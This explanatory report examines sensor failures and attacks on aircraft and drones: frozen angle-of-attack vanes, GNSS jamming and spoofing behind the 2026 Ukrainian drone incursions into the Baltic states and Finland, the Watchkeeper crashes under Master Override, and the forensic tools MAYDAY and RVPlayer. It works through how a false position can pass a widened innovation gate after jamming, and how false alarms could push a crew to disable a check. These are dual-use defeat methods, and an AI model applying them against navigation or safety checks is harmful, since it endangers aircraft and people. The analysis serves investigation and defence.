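The XL accident shows that, to exploit that dependence, an attacker would only need to make two false readings match each other. The readings would not have to follow the aircraft's movements, since freezing them near a normal value was enough in the accident. One sound or source of interference can disturb several similar sensors together, so an attacker may not have to target each one separately. Once two have failed in the same way, a majority rule can make the software discard the only good sensor.

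Two sensors stuck at a high angle could create the opposite danger. Pen Test Partners, a security company, describes an A321 that made an uncommanded descent after an apparent problem with its angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft landed safely. The company reports no attack, but it asks what a voting algorithm does when more than one sensor fails with the same incorrect value.

Software can look for frozen sensors without knowing the correct value. A vane should move when the aircraft slows, climbs or extends its flaps, so one that stays still through all of these is suspect even if the neighbouring vane gives the same reading. An attacker could feed both sensors the same moving signal, but would have to make it consistent with the aircraft's speed, weight and flight path. The crew's slowdown was in effect such a test, and at 14,000 feet it would have exposed the blocked sensors with far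 more room to recover.

### What the recorders held and lacked

The XL recorders sank with the aircraft. Investigators received them within three days but could not read them safely at first. In January 2009, specialists at the manufacturer removed short circuits and damaged components from the circuit boards and recovered data for the whole flight. The data showed when sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving and the angles at which they stuck.

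The evidence for sensor 3 is less direct. The BEA inferred that it was working from the stall warning, which sounded close to the angle that should trigger it. The recorder probably did not store sensor 3's own readings, since investigators would not have needed this inference if it had. They could therefore establish that the sensor worked when the warning sounded, but less about how far it had disagreed with the other two during the previous 40 minutes.

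On the Qantas aircraft, the flight data recorder stored the corrected angle of attack, along with other outputs such as airspeed, altitude and pitch. Investigators matched two of the recorded spikes to the two pitch-downs. Neither the flight data recorder nor a second recorder for routine data stored the uncorrected angle, the pitch rate or the total air pressure. The units sent the corrected angle 16 times a second, so a recorder that kept only one value each second would miss most spikes shorter than half a second.

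The spikes probably came from mislabelled data. Each value that a unit sends carries a label identifying it as, for example, altitude or angle of attack. ATSB concluded that the processor in unit 1 had intermittently attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. Investigators can test this by looking for a spike's value among the other recorded data, but only if a recorder stored the quantity it came from.

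The ATSB never determined how the processor made this error or what triggered it. It examined software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. A high-energy atmospheric particle could have struck a chip, but the ATSB had too little evidence to decide whether one did.

According to the ATSB, more complete recordings of the unit's output might have helped investigators trace more spikes to their source, but would not have captured what happened inside the processor. The unit's built-in tests did not check for mislabelled air data, and a failed unit worked normally after being switched off and on again. An attack that corrupted the processor in the same way might leave an identical flight recording.

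## Satellite-navigation spoofing in the field, 2024 to 2026

Investigators of the two Airbus accidents could read much of the flight data, but no government appears to have published any flight data from the Ukrainian attack drones that strayed into Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland in 2026. Officials mostly blame Russian interference with GNSS, which could have left the drones with no satellite position or with a false one. The difference matters because a plausibility check works by rejecting false positions, and a drone with no GNSS position has none to reject.

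### Four countries in one week

On 23 March 2026, a drone crashed at Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania. Two days later, one came down in Latvia's Krāslava district and another hit a chimney at Estonia's Auvere power plant. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) links the first crash to an attack on the Russian oil port of Primorsk and suggests the other two may have been heading for Ust-Luga, another Russian port.

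Two drones came down in south-eastern Finland on 29 March, and searchers later found two more. All four carried a few kilograms of explosives, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). One exploded when it hit trees, the authorities destroyed the other three in controlled detonations, and nobody was hurt.

On 7 May, three drones entered Latvia from Russia. Two crashed and the third flew out. Four empty oil tanks in Rēzekne suffered damage, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that Rēzekne is nearly 50 km from the Russian border, and that the defence minister and then the prime minister resigned over the failure to stop the drones. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over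 Estonia.

The incursions continued into the winter. Lithuania's prime minister reported four drones across the region on the night of 11 November, according to Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026), and another drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 drones in Estonian airspace on 12 days and compared this with the thousands that attacked Russian targets near Estonia. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia.

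### What the authorities established

The clearest published finding comes from Finland, where the police and border guard concluded that strong GNSS jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown off course the four Ukrainian drones that came down in the country. The drones were not aimed at Finland, according to *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026). The investigators used technical examinations, surveillance data and information from other countries, including Ukraine, according to Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*.

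The investigators traced the drones' routes over the Gulf of Finland but told Demokraatti that they could not know exactly where the flights began. The Finnish word used for the cause, *häirintä*, can mean interference in general, so it may not rule out spoofing. Police first identified one drone as an AN196, according to DW, but the later investigation described all four as a smaller type called Vendetta. Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery* questions whether drones with such a short range could have flown from Ukraine. A launch site closer to Finland would have given navigation errors less time to build up.

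In the other three countries, officials have established less about the cause:

- **Lithuania:** The prime minister confirmed that the first drone was Ukrainian. The defence minister called electronic warfare a very likely cause, according to Press.lv's *Белорусский дрон опять залетел в Литву и оказался… украинским*. He also said that neither Lithuania nor Belarus had detected the drone in flight.
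- **Latvia:** The defence ministry held Russia responsible for the Rēzekne incident because its electronic warfare can divert Ukrainian drones. The same statement said that nobody could confirm the drones' origin until the investigation ended.
- **Estonia:** The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports Russian GPS spoofing and jamming at the time of the shootdown. This establishes the conditions in which the drone flew, but not what its receiver did.

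Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case because the explosion had left too little of the drone to determine its origin, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. Herem nevertheless includes the drone in his count of Ukrainian drones. Besides jamming and spoofing, his list of possible causes includes human or technical errors in programming the route and physical damage from Russian air defences.

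### Whether Russia steered the drones

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says Russia deliberately diverts Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states and that Ukrainian intelligence confirms this, according to RBC-Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* (2026) relays a British newspaper's claim that the false signals come from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. Neither account includes data that an outsider could check. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, considers claims of systematic takeover exaggerated and navigation errors more plausible.

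The second view fits better with what precise steering requires. At White Sands, the attacker had to know the drone's true position to within metres, but the drone that reached Lithuania flew too low for the radars there to detect. Russia would not need such precise control to push a drone away from a port, and a drone pushed off a route along the border may well end up in a neighbouring country.

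In July 2025, two Russian Gerbera drones aimed at Ukraine entered Lithuania. Investigators concluded that Ukrainian electronic warfare had accidentally diverted them, according to Jauns.lv's *В Литве завершена операция по сбору обломков украинского дрона*.

### How the drones probably navigate

Dominykas Petrulaitis, an aeronautics specialist at Vilnius Gediminas Technical University, told the Lithuanian news site Lrytas that Ukrainian long-range drones follow a route programmed before launch, with GNSS as the main source of position and inertial navigation as a backup. Many run a modified version of ArduPilot, which may still include ArduPilot's innovation test, but the modifications and gate settings are not public.

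Petrulaitis says that even good MEMS accelerometers build up a position error of about 50 m in 17 minutes, and cheap ones more. This is optimistic for a complete navigation system, because a constant accelerometer error of only 0.0001 m/s², the accuracy Tanıl and colleagues assumed for an airliner, would produce 50 m in that time. The 50 m figure may cover only the sensors' random noise. A small drone also has gyroscope errors, which tilt the calculated horizontal and make the position estimate drift much faster.

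A fixed-wing drone can limit this drift by dead reckoning, calculating its position from its last known position, its airspeed and its heading. If the software keeps using its last wind estimate and the real wind changes by 10 m/s, the drone drifts 36 km in an hour without measuring any error. This wind error requires no false signal and could explain why the Finnish authorities name both jamming and the weather.

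### Jamming first, false signals second

The innovation test is much less likely to reject a false signal that arrives after a period of jamming, because the test's limit has widened with the filter's uncertainty.

Suppose the predicted position has a standard deviation of 200 m when the receiver starts reporting positions again. With a gate of 5, the filter accepts an error of up to 5 × 200 = 1,000 m. A false position 900 m from the predicted one has a test ratio of 900² / 1,000² = 0.81 and passes. Before the jamming, when the standard deviation was 0.8 m and the limit was 4 m, the same position would have had a ratio of about 50,000.

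How soon the uncertainty reaches 200 m depends on the sensors. The table compares the inertial drift that Petrulaitis gives, assuming it grows with the square of time, with dead reckoning in which the wind estimate has a constant error with a standard deviation of 2 m/s:

| Time without GNSS | Inertial drift | Limit with a gate of 5 | Dead-reckoning drift | Limit with a gate of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
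| 100 seconds | 0.5 m | 5 m | 200 m | 1 km |
| 20 minutes | 70 m | 350 m | 2.4 km | 12 km |
| 1 hour | 620 m | 3.1 km | 7.2 km | 36 km |

A drone near the Russian border could plausibly lose GNSS for 20 minutes. In ERR Novaator's *GPS-häired muudavad satelliitnavigatsiooni järjest vähem usaldusväärseks*, Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, describes a reported network of small jammers, some mounted on mobile-phone masts, each of which may cover a radius of about 25 km. A drone flying at 150 km/h would need 20 minutes to cross one of these areas, and several in a row could deprive it of GNSS for hours.

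Accepting the false position can also make the filter reject correct readings later. Because the prediction is so uncertain and the receiver reports an accuracy of about a metre, the gain K is almost 1 and the estimate jumps nearly the whole 900 m. The filter's uncertainty then falls back to about 0.8 m, and the limit returns to about 4 m, now centred on the false position. If the receiver picks up the real satellites again, the position it calculates from them is about 900 m from the estimate and fails the test.

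A narrower gate would not solve this, because it could also reject the real position, and a reset would then restart the filter from whichever signal the receiver is tracking.

Velocity is a better check because its error stays limited during dead reckoning. A wind error of 2 m/s makes the predicted ground speed wrong by about 2 m/s, however long the jamming lasts, so a gate of 5 accepts a difference of up to about 10 m/s. If a transmitter broadcast one fixed position to every receiver in range, a drone flying at 42 m/s would receive a GNSS velocity of zero, which has a test ratio of about 17. To pass, the false position would have to move at roughly the drone's speed and in its direction, which one signal could not do for several drones flying in different directions. The check still needs a rule to stop the filter from resetting to a position whose velocity it has just rejected.

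An antenna can block some false signals before they reach the filter. Petrulaitis says Russia's Geran drones carry multi-element antennas that favour signals from the sky and can suppress up to 15 or 16 ground transmitters. This method also relies on a physical limit, since satellite signals cannot come from below the horizon. He says Ukrainian drones usually lack such protection because Ukraine relies on large numbers of cheap drones and accepts that some will not arrive.

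### What only the flight data could settle

In an earlier case, the flight path was little evidence of why a drone strayed. A Ukrainian drone that crashed in Estonia in August 2025 had probably entered Latvia from Russia and flown in a straight line into Estonia, according to ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County*. A drone holding its heading without GNSS would fly roughly straight, and so would one whose receiver kept reporting the same false position, because the direction from that position to the next waypoint would not change. A drone flying normally towards a wrongly programmed waypoint would also fly straight.

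Data from the receiver and the state estimator could distinguish these causes:

| Possible cause | GNSS receiver data | State estimator data |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming followed by inaccurate dead reckoning | No position for a long period | Growing uncertainty and no GNSS innovations |
| A false position that passes a widened gate | No position, then one in the wrong place | One large innovation with a test ratio below 1, then small ones |
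| A false position accepted by a reset | Positions that conflict with airspeed and heading | A test ratio above 1, then a sudden jump in the estimate |
| A wrongly programmed route | Normal positions throughout | Small innovations while the drone follows the route |
| Damage from air defences | Normal positions, at least at first | Small innovations while the drone fails to follow the route |

Herem says the surviving parts found in Estonia have provided no evidence that Ukraine deliberately routed drones through the country. How much this means depends on whether those parts included a readable memory chip, which is unclear. Investigators at Auvere had only fragments, and the controlled detonations in Finland may also have destroyed recorded data. Ukraine could help by releasing the programmed routes, but these would reveal how it avoids Russian air defences.

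The 2026 incidents are, for now, good evidence that GNSS interference can defeat an autonomous aircraft's navigation system as a whole. They do not show that any drone's plausibility check accepted a false position, or that a check correctly rejected one and the drone then drifted off course.

### When GPS corrects an airliner's inertial system

An airliner has better inertial sensors than a cheap attack drone and more navigation sources to compare. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* describes how an airliner's systems check GPS against inertial navigation and ground radio beacons.

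Many systems use GPS to correct the inertial position, so it is a reliable reference only if false GPS positions have not already made it wrong. If a false GPS position drifts sideways at 3 m/s and the correction removes 1% of the difference between the two positions every second, the difference levels off, as it does with the slow drift that stays inside an autopilot's gate. In this example, it levels off at 3 / 0.01 = 300 m.

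After ten minutes, the GPS position is wrong by 1,800 m and the GPS-corrected inertial position by 1,500 m, but the two are only 300 m apart. An inertial system without GPS corrections that drifts by 1 km an hour would be wrong by only about 170 m, so its position would differ from the GPS position by at least 1.6 km.

Switching GPS off at this stage stops further corruption but leaves the inertial position off by 1.5 km. If the software's velocity estimate has also been corrupted, the error keeps growing. Three inertial units corrected with the same GPS data would agree on the wrong position, much as the two frozen sensors agreed on the XL Airways flight.

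The false position can then reach the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If an aircraft is flying at 3,000 m over a plain and the false position puts it over a 3,500 m mountain, the system calculates that the aircraft is 500 m underground and warns the crew to climb. The cockpit map may show the same mountain, since it can use the same false position. A false position over flat land is more dangerous because it can suppress a warning about a real mountain ahead.

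A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly and could contradict a false terrain warning. But a crew has only seconds to respond to a real warning, and an unnecessary climb is usually far less harmful than hitting a mountain. Repeated false warnings could also slow a crew's reaction to a real one.

### Checking the position with radio beacons

Distance measuring equipment (DME) gives the distance to a ground station by radio, without satellites. Suppose an aircraft is 60 km from a station and its calculated position is off by 1.5 km, directly away from the station. The calculated distance is then 61.5 km. With a standard deviation of 200 m and a gate of 5, the limit is 1 km, and the 1.5 km disagreement has a test ratio of 2.25.

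If the same error points sideways, the calculated distance is wrong by only about 19 m, which is far too little to detect, so the aircraft needs a second station in a different direction. It can also use a VOR beacon, which gives the direction from the station. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, pilots can also stop using a doubtful source and ask air traffic controllers for a heading. A drone flying a programmed route without a radio link cannot get this help.

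Interference is common enough around the Baltic for these backups to matter every day. Müürsepp describes maps that mark an area red if more than 10% of the aircraft crossing it in the previous day detected GPS interference. The areas around Estonia, Finland and Kaliningrad are marked red. The percentage counts brief and serious disruption alike, and it may undercount spoofing because an aircraft that accepts a convincing false position detects no interference.

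### Cameras as a second source of position

A camera can partly replace GNSS when a drone loses the satellite signal. Petrulaitis describes drones that switch to inertial or camera-based navigation when this happens, and software that recognises a location from a map loaded before the flight.

Tracking how the ground moves between images gives the distance travelled, but its errors accumulate. If the error is 1% of the distance, the position is off by 1 km after 100 km. With a standard deviation of 1 km, a gate of 5 standard deviations would accept a false GNSS position 900 m away. Matching images with a stored map gives an absolute position whose error does not grow. If a match is accurate to 20 m, the same gate has a limit of about 100 m and would reject the false position, with a test ratio of 81.

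Map matching works best if it runs throughout the flight, because a large position uncertainty leaves too much ground to search. At a height of 300 m, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a square about 350 m across. If the position error has a standard deviation of 200 m and the software searches out to 5 standard deviations, the search area is about 26 times as large as one image. After 20 minutes of dead reckoning with the wind error in the table, it is about 3,800 times as large. A larger search area makes a false match more likely, because the software has to compare the image with more places.

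The routes near the Baltic are also difficult for cameras. Open water has no fixed features to match, and moving waves disturb measurements of speed over the ground. Snow changes how the land looks, and low cloud can hide it. The drone that hit the Auvere chimney arrived at 3:43 a.m., when an ordinary camera would have had little light. A thermal camera can work in the dark, but according to Petrulaitis, newer versions of the Bober drone use theirs to recognise the target in the last seconds of flight.

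Cost may determine whether such drones carry a second source of position data. Petrulaitis says that combining several kinds of sensors requires expensive components, while Ukraine's strategy depends on large numbers of cheap drones. An attacker that can accept losing some drones to interference may find it cheaper to launch more drones than to add sensors, even when the lost drones fall in countries that have no say in the decision.

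## The Watchkeeper accidents and the record of overrides

The British Army's Watchkeeper drone accidents are far better documented than the drone incursions into the Baltic states. Two Watchkeepers crashed while landing in Britain, in October 2014 and November 2015. Each time, the software registered the aircraft as on the ground while it was still flying, and the crew had switched off the checks that could have stopped the landing. Bad weather, not an attack, produced the misleading sensor data in both cases.

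The Watchkeeper is a propeller aircraft with a wingspan of 11 m and a maximum mass of 500 kg. Its crew sends commands from a ground station, but only the on-board computer moves the control surfaces, and the aircraft lands automatically.

### West Wales, October 2014

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was flying the aircraft WK031 at West Wales Airport. The crew worked for UAV Tactical Systems, the drone's manufacturer, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal reports that the crew ended the flight after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast.

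The crew expected the laser altimeters to perform poorly over a wet runway and knew that a height discrepancy would abort the landing. They therefore overrode the altimeter check and selected Master Override, which suppresses every automatic abort.

Turbulence then led the computer to register a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m) up. The computer pushed the nose down, as it does after a real landing to press the nose wheel onto the runway, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The ground station displayed a successful landing, so the crew learned of the crash only from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

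The Ministry of Defence published *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) nine months after the second crash, although the Army had received safety advice in February 2015 about the first crash.

### How the software detected a touchdown

According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the landing system could get the aircraft's height from air pressure, GPS, a radar beside the runway and two laser altimeters under the fuselage. The lasers came on at the "connect point", the last waypoint before the approach.

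The Watchkeeper had a switch on its nose wheel, but the landing software did not use it to detect touchdown. A prototype had a touchdown switch on the main landing gear, but Thales UK, the main contractor, removed it because such switches had failed on an earlier drone and rough airstrips could damage them. Amazon's MK30 also lacked its predecessor's landing switches.

Instead, the software looked for a sequence of events. A laser height below 1 m for a tenth of a second opened a time window for detecting a touchdown. The computer then calculated:

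touch value = extra vertical load (in m/s²) − pitch rate (in degrees per second)

It registered a touch when this value stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second. The pitch rate is negative when the nose drops, so a landing jolt of 4 m/s² with the nose dropping at 4 degrees a second gives 8. But lowering the nose at 9 degrees a second in flight, while the vertical load falls by 1 m/s², also gives 8.

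The computer registered a bounce if the vertical load was slightly below normal after the first touch. It registered the aircraft as settled on the ground once the load rose to about 10% above normal. An aircraft that briefly lowers its nose and then levels off can produce the whole sequence without touching the ground.

Several checks should have stopped a landing based on false data:

| Automatic abort | Condition | Override for this check alone |
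|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity | Aircraft too close to the ground early in the approach | Altitude Deviation |
| Altimeter failure | One laser fails, or the two disagree | Altitude Difference |
| Touchdown timeout | Aircraft not rolling freely within 2.8 seconds of first reading a height below 1 m | None |
| Height contradiction | Lasers disagree with GPS height just before touchdown | None |

Master Override suppressed all four, though the crew could still abort the landing manually. The override could also loosen the touchdown test. If the computer found a laser fault late in the approach, the time window opened at 20 m instead of 1 m, to allow for errors in GPS height. This rule could explain how WK031 registered a touchdown at 3 to 4.6 m, if its computer had found such a fault.

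### Boscombe Down, November 2015

On 2 November 2015, an Army crew flew WK006 on a training flight from Boscombe Down in southern England. At landing, the cloud base was below 100 feet (30 m) and visibility was 200 m. The radar beside the runway was not working, so the aircraft had to land using GPS.

The crew's reference cards instructed them to select Altitude Deviation when there was cloud below the connect point, because cloud could trigger false ground-proximity warnings. The recorded times are in UTC:

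| Time | Height above ground | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:40 | – | The crew selects Altitude Deviation |
| 15:38:05 | Over 90 m | First approach: the lasers read 0.53 m and 0.85 m; the landing times out and aborts |
| 15:42:54 | Over 90 m | Second approach: the computer registers a touch and a bounce; the landing times out and aborts |
| 15:45:40 | – | The crew selects Master Override |
| 15:49:46.00 | 110 m | Third approach: the lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m |
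| 15:49:47.20 | – | The computer registers a touch, then a bounce 0.05 seconds later |
| 15:49:48.80 | – | The landing times out, but Master Override prevents an abort |
| 15:49:49.50 | 99 m | The computer registers the aircraft as on the ground |
| 15:50:25.50 | 41 m | The computer rejects both lasers |
| 15:50:46.55 | About 7 m | The tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 15:50:48.00 | 0 m | The aircraft hits the runway with its nose 35° down |

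In 2014, the crew and the computer both registered a landing that had not happened. In 2015, the computer registered the aircraft as on the ground for almost a minute while the crew was still waiting for it to land. The crew's two clues were a brief "Air Jump" message, which indicates a bounce, and a timeout caution that had also appeared on the first two approaches.

The computer registered the aircraft as on the ground and rejected the lasers 36 seconds later, but it did not then recheck the aircraft's status. The software allowed only one bounce per landing, so it could not change the status back to airborne.

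An earlier comparison with another height source would easily have exposed the false laser readings. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes the inquiry's finding that the computer did not compare the lasers with barometric or GPS height when it first used the lasers. With the GNSS height error and gate assumed for the MK30, a laser reading of 0.94 m at 110 m would have a test ratio of over 200.

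### Separating a sensor error from a logic error and a decision

The investigators could identify the sensor error because the aircraft's computer had recorded the laser heights alongside barometric height. Both lasers read less than 1 m on all three approaches while the aircraft was over 90 m up.

To find the logic error, the investigators needed the software's specification as well as the recorded accelerations, pitch rate and software states. The manufacturers let them read the specification under supervision. The investigators applied its rules to the recorded data and found that the computer had followed them, so the fault was in the rules. Without the specification, they could have mistaken a premature "on ground" state for a computer malfunction.

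The ground station logged both overrides and when the crew selected them. Evidence of the crew's reasons came from audio recordings and interviews. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) judged the selection of Master Override "premature" and found no formal assessment of its risks. The officer who had authorised the flight was in the ground station but did not put on a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully with the crew.

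The recorded laser heights could not show what had reflected the light. Elbit, the company responsible for the aircraft, attributed the readings to cloud, which fits the weather and the repeated errors at the same point in the approach. The specification was ambiguous about which height measurement opened the touchdown window. One note gave GPS altitude as the aircraft's altitude, and Elbit had to confirm that the software used the laser height.

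The computer also did not record one brief landing state on the second approach, probably because the state began and ended between two of the computer's 50-millisecond cycles. The unit's records were too poor for the investigators to establish how much recent practice individual crew members had.

### When an override helps and when it harms

If a faulty altimeter causes the check to abort every approach, an aircraft that aborts each time will eventually run out of fuel and crash. Thales recommended Master Override for cases where another landing attempt could increase the risk to life. Human intervention also saved the small drone whose filter diverged after a GPS fault.

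This argument was weak for WK006, which had plenty of fuel. It took off with about 79 kg and burned roughly 6 kg an hour, so with a 6 kg reserve it could have flown for about another seven hours, enough for some 60 more approaches at seven minutes per circuit. The fog might have lasted through many of them, since an hour after the crash the cloud base was only about 200 feet (60 m), still below the connect point. But the crew had time to ask the manufacturer why the landings were aborting.

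The main argument against overrides is that a crew may switch off a correct warning along with the false ones. The ground-proximity warning was false because the aircraft was not close to the ground. The timeout was valid because the computer had detected signs of a landing that had not happened. Both had the same cause, so a crew that had learned to distrust the first had reason to distrust the second.

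Although the ground-proximity warning was false, obeying it would have aborted the approach and protected the aircraft. A false warning is still evidence of a faulty sensor, and overriding it does not stop other software from using that sensor's data. A safer override would have excluded the lasers from the whole landing system. The touchdown window would then have stayed closed under Master Override until the aircraft was 20 m above the runway.

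An attacker could cause false alarms until the crew disables a check, then supply the false data that the check would have caught. The crew of WK006 selected Master Override after only two aborted landings.

### What an override log should hold

An override log records each human or software action that disables or overrules a check. The table shows how it could describe Master Override on WK006 and, with invented values, an autopilot's reset to a GNSS position that it had been rejecting:

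| Entry | Master Override on WK006 | Reset by a state estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted | The crew, after talking to the authorising officer | The state estimator |
| Time on the sensors' clock | Selected at 15:45:40; prevented an abort at 15:49:48.80 | 14:02:17.40 |
| Check overruled | Touchdown timeout | Gate on GNSS position |
| Value and limit | No free roll after 2.8 s; limit 2.8 s | Innovation 60 m; limit 20 m; test ratio 9 |
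| Information displayed | Timeout caution | "Position reset" |
| Reason given | To prevent another abort | Seven seconds of rejected readings |
| Check restored | Not before the crash | 14:02:17.60, centred on the new position |

The log needs one entry when the crew selects Master Override and another each time the override prevents an abort. The crew selected it four minutes before the third approach began, when no check was failing, so an entry for the selection alone would not show which protection the aircraft later lost.

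The log should identify the check that the software disabled, because the button's label can be misleading. On the Watchkeeper, the Altitude Deviation and Ground Proximity overrides were swapped, a fault the operators knew about. An investigator who had only the button's name could have attributed the crew's choice to the wrong warning. The log should also name the sensor that produced each value, which would have resolved the specification's ambiguity about height.

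The displayed message belongs in the log because it can differ from the aircraft's behaviour. When a single-check override prevented an abort, the Watchkeeper's screen still showed "ATOL Landing Aborted" while the aircraft continued to land. (ATOL is the automatic take-off and landing system.)

All entries need the same clock because the order of events can matter. Only 1.45 seconds passed between the nose-down command on WK006 and the impact. If the crew had pressed the abort button during the dive, a ground-station clock two seconds behind would have timestamped the press before the nose-down command, and the computer would have appeared to have failed to respond to a timely abort.

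Software can disable checks without an operator's command. At the final approach point, the Watchkeeper's software switched off flight-envelope protection, which normally keeps the aircraft within safe limits. It was designed to do this, but a log should still record it so that investigators know which protections were available. A reset by a state estimator is even easier to miss, because the innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted values) immediately becomes small again. If the log omits the reset, investigators can mistake a false position for a successful recovery.

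A log is also useful before an accident, if someone reads it. The false laser readings were in the aircraft's data almost 13 minutes before WK006 crashed. Routine review could reveal how often crews use an override and how often those flights end safely, whereas accident inquiries mainly cover the failures. The Defence Safety Authority found that routine use of the procedure for landing with cloud below the connect point had contributed to the crash. Janes reports that after two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017, the authority's former head, Richard Felton, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not making full use of the available data.

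### What the log can show about a decision

An investigator can judge whether an overruled warning was true by comparing the logged value with independent sensors. For WK006, the investigator can also compare the second and third approaches. The computer registered a touch and a bounce on both, and the timeout condition occurred both times. The aircraft climbed away safely from the second approach, flown without Master Override, but crashed on the third, when the override was on. Where no second sensor or similar approach exists, investigators may have to replay the sensor data with the check enabled, and the result depends on how accurately they can simulate the flight.

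The log is weaker evidence of what the operator was thinking. It can show that a warning was on the screen, but not that anyone read or understood it. When recording the reason for an override, an operator in a hurry may choose the first option on the menu, and an operator who fills it in later may choose the easiest to defend.

The crew of WK006 selected Master Override to prevent another abort, but they could have had several motives for wanting to land on that attempt. They had agreed to land between 15:30 and 16:00, the fog had not lifted as forecast, and two approaches had already failed. The log entry would be the same whichever of these mattered most to them. Interviews can help distinguish these motives, but they take place after the crash, when the crew already knows that the timeout was a valid warning.

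## Reconstructing an attack from recorded sensor data

The investigators of the 2015 Watchkeeper crash found the faulty rule by applying the landing software's specification to the recorded data. Two research tools, MAYDAY and RVPlayer, automate parts of this work for small drones. MAYDAY traces a crash back to a bug in the autopilot's code. RVPlayer simulates the accident repeatedly, with different settings or with events removed, to find which setting or event caused it.

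### MAYDAY: from the crash back to the code

An ordinary flight log contains the drone's speed, tilt and position, but not which parts of the program ran. In *From Control Model to Program*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) modified ArduPilot to log that too. Their version records the execution of about 40% of the program's basic blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches.

After a crash, MAYDAY searches the flight data for the controller that first went wrong, such as the one for horizontal velocity. It then uses the program log to find the code through which the bad value reached that controller.

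In one case, an operator increased a setting that determines how strongly the drone corrects its speed. ArduPilot accepted the new value without checking its range. The drone flew straight without trouble, then became unstable after a scheduled turn and crashed. More than 9,000 control cycles separated the change from the first visible error. MAYDAY narrowed the search for the bug to 34 basic blocks, including the code that lacked the range check.

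Another bug was in a plausibility check. ArduPilot should have rejected any command to fly slower than 20 cm/s, but the code compared this minimum with the drone's current speed limit instead of the requested one. The drone therefore accepted a command to slow from 2 m/s to 15 cm/s. It rejected every later speed command because its current limit was below the minimum. All its sensors were correct, and it held 15 cm/s accurately.

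Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs, which they reproduced in a simulator for safety. None of the accidents involved a spoofed sensor, though an attacker could trigger most of the bugs by sending a command. MAYDAY flagged between 22 and 137 lines of code per accident, and the bug was always among them. A simpler analysis without the program log flagged thousands of basic blocks per accident.

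The modified autopilot wrote 1.3 GB in a 30-minute flight, almost all of it program data. Logging took 7.6% of each control cycle. Individual tasks took between 8% and 170% longer, but the extra time averaged only 3.3% of their deadlines, and every task still met its deadline.

Kim and colleagues consider MAYDAY unsuitable for investigating GPS spoofing and other physical attacks on sensors. In such an attack, the program can run as designed on false data, so there may be no bug to find.

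### RVPlayer: flying the accident again

Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, record enough data to simulate the flight again under changed conditions. A model predicts the drone's motion from its motor commands, and the software attributes the remaining motion to wind and other outside forces:

disturbance = measured rate of change − rate of change predicted by the model

Here the rate of change covers the drone's whole state, including its velocity and rotation. Recording the disturbance separately matters because a measured acceleration combines the effects of wind and motors. If an investigator changes a setting in the simulation, the motors respond differently and the measured acceleration no longer applies, but the simulator can still apply the recorded wind.

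In one example, an attacker raises a speed-control setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone completes deliveries for several days, then crashes when a sharp turn coincides with a strong gust. The replays separate the possible causes:

| Replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | Crash |
| Without the malicious change | Stable flight |
| Without an unrelated change to another setting | Instability |
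| Without the gust | Stable flight |

The crash therefore required both the malicious setting and the gust. RVPlayer automates the search for such combinations. In tests of 12 attacks that changed settings, it identified the responsible settings every time, after 112 to 178 replays and 33 to 141 minutes of computing.

Spoofing requires another method because the recorded readings are false. RVPlayer starts from the position of the wreck, which investigators can measure independently. If the last GPS position is 900 m from the wreck, GPS is suspect. If the positions match, RVPlayer uses GPS to check the IMU, then uses both to check the barometer and compass.

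The method cannot verify the barometer or compass if the GPS and IMU data are both false. It might also miss GPS spoofing if the attacker stopped transmitting before the crash, because the final position could then be correct.

To estimate when spoofing began, RVPlayer calculates the second derivative of the difference between the GPS position and the position calculated from the IMU. When a false drift starts, this derivative has a brief spike:

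spike ≈ drift speed × readings per second

If the GPS position starts drifting at 0.5 m/s and is recorded five times a second, the start of the drift appears as an acceleration spike of 2.5 m/s², far more than a typical accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s². However, the derivation leaves out GPS noise. A random error of 0.8 m in each position would add noise of about 49 m/s² to the second derivative and hide the spike. Real GPS errors change more gradually and software can smooth them, but the start of a slow drift is still harder to time than the equation implies. In the spoofing tests on drones and small ground vehicles, the estimated start was wrong by 0.5 to 2.3 seconds.

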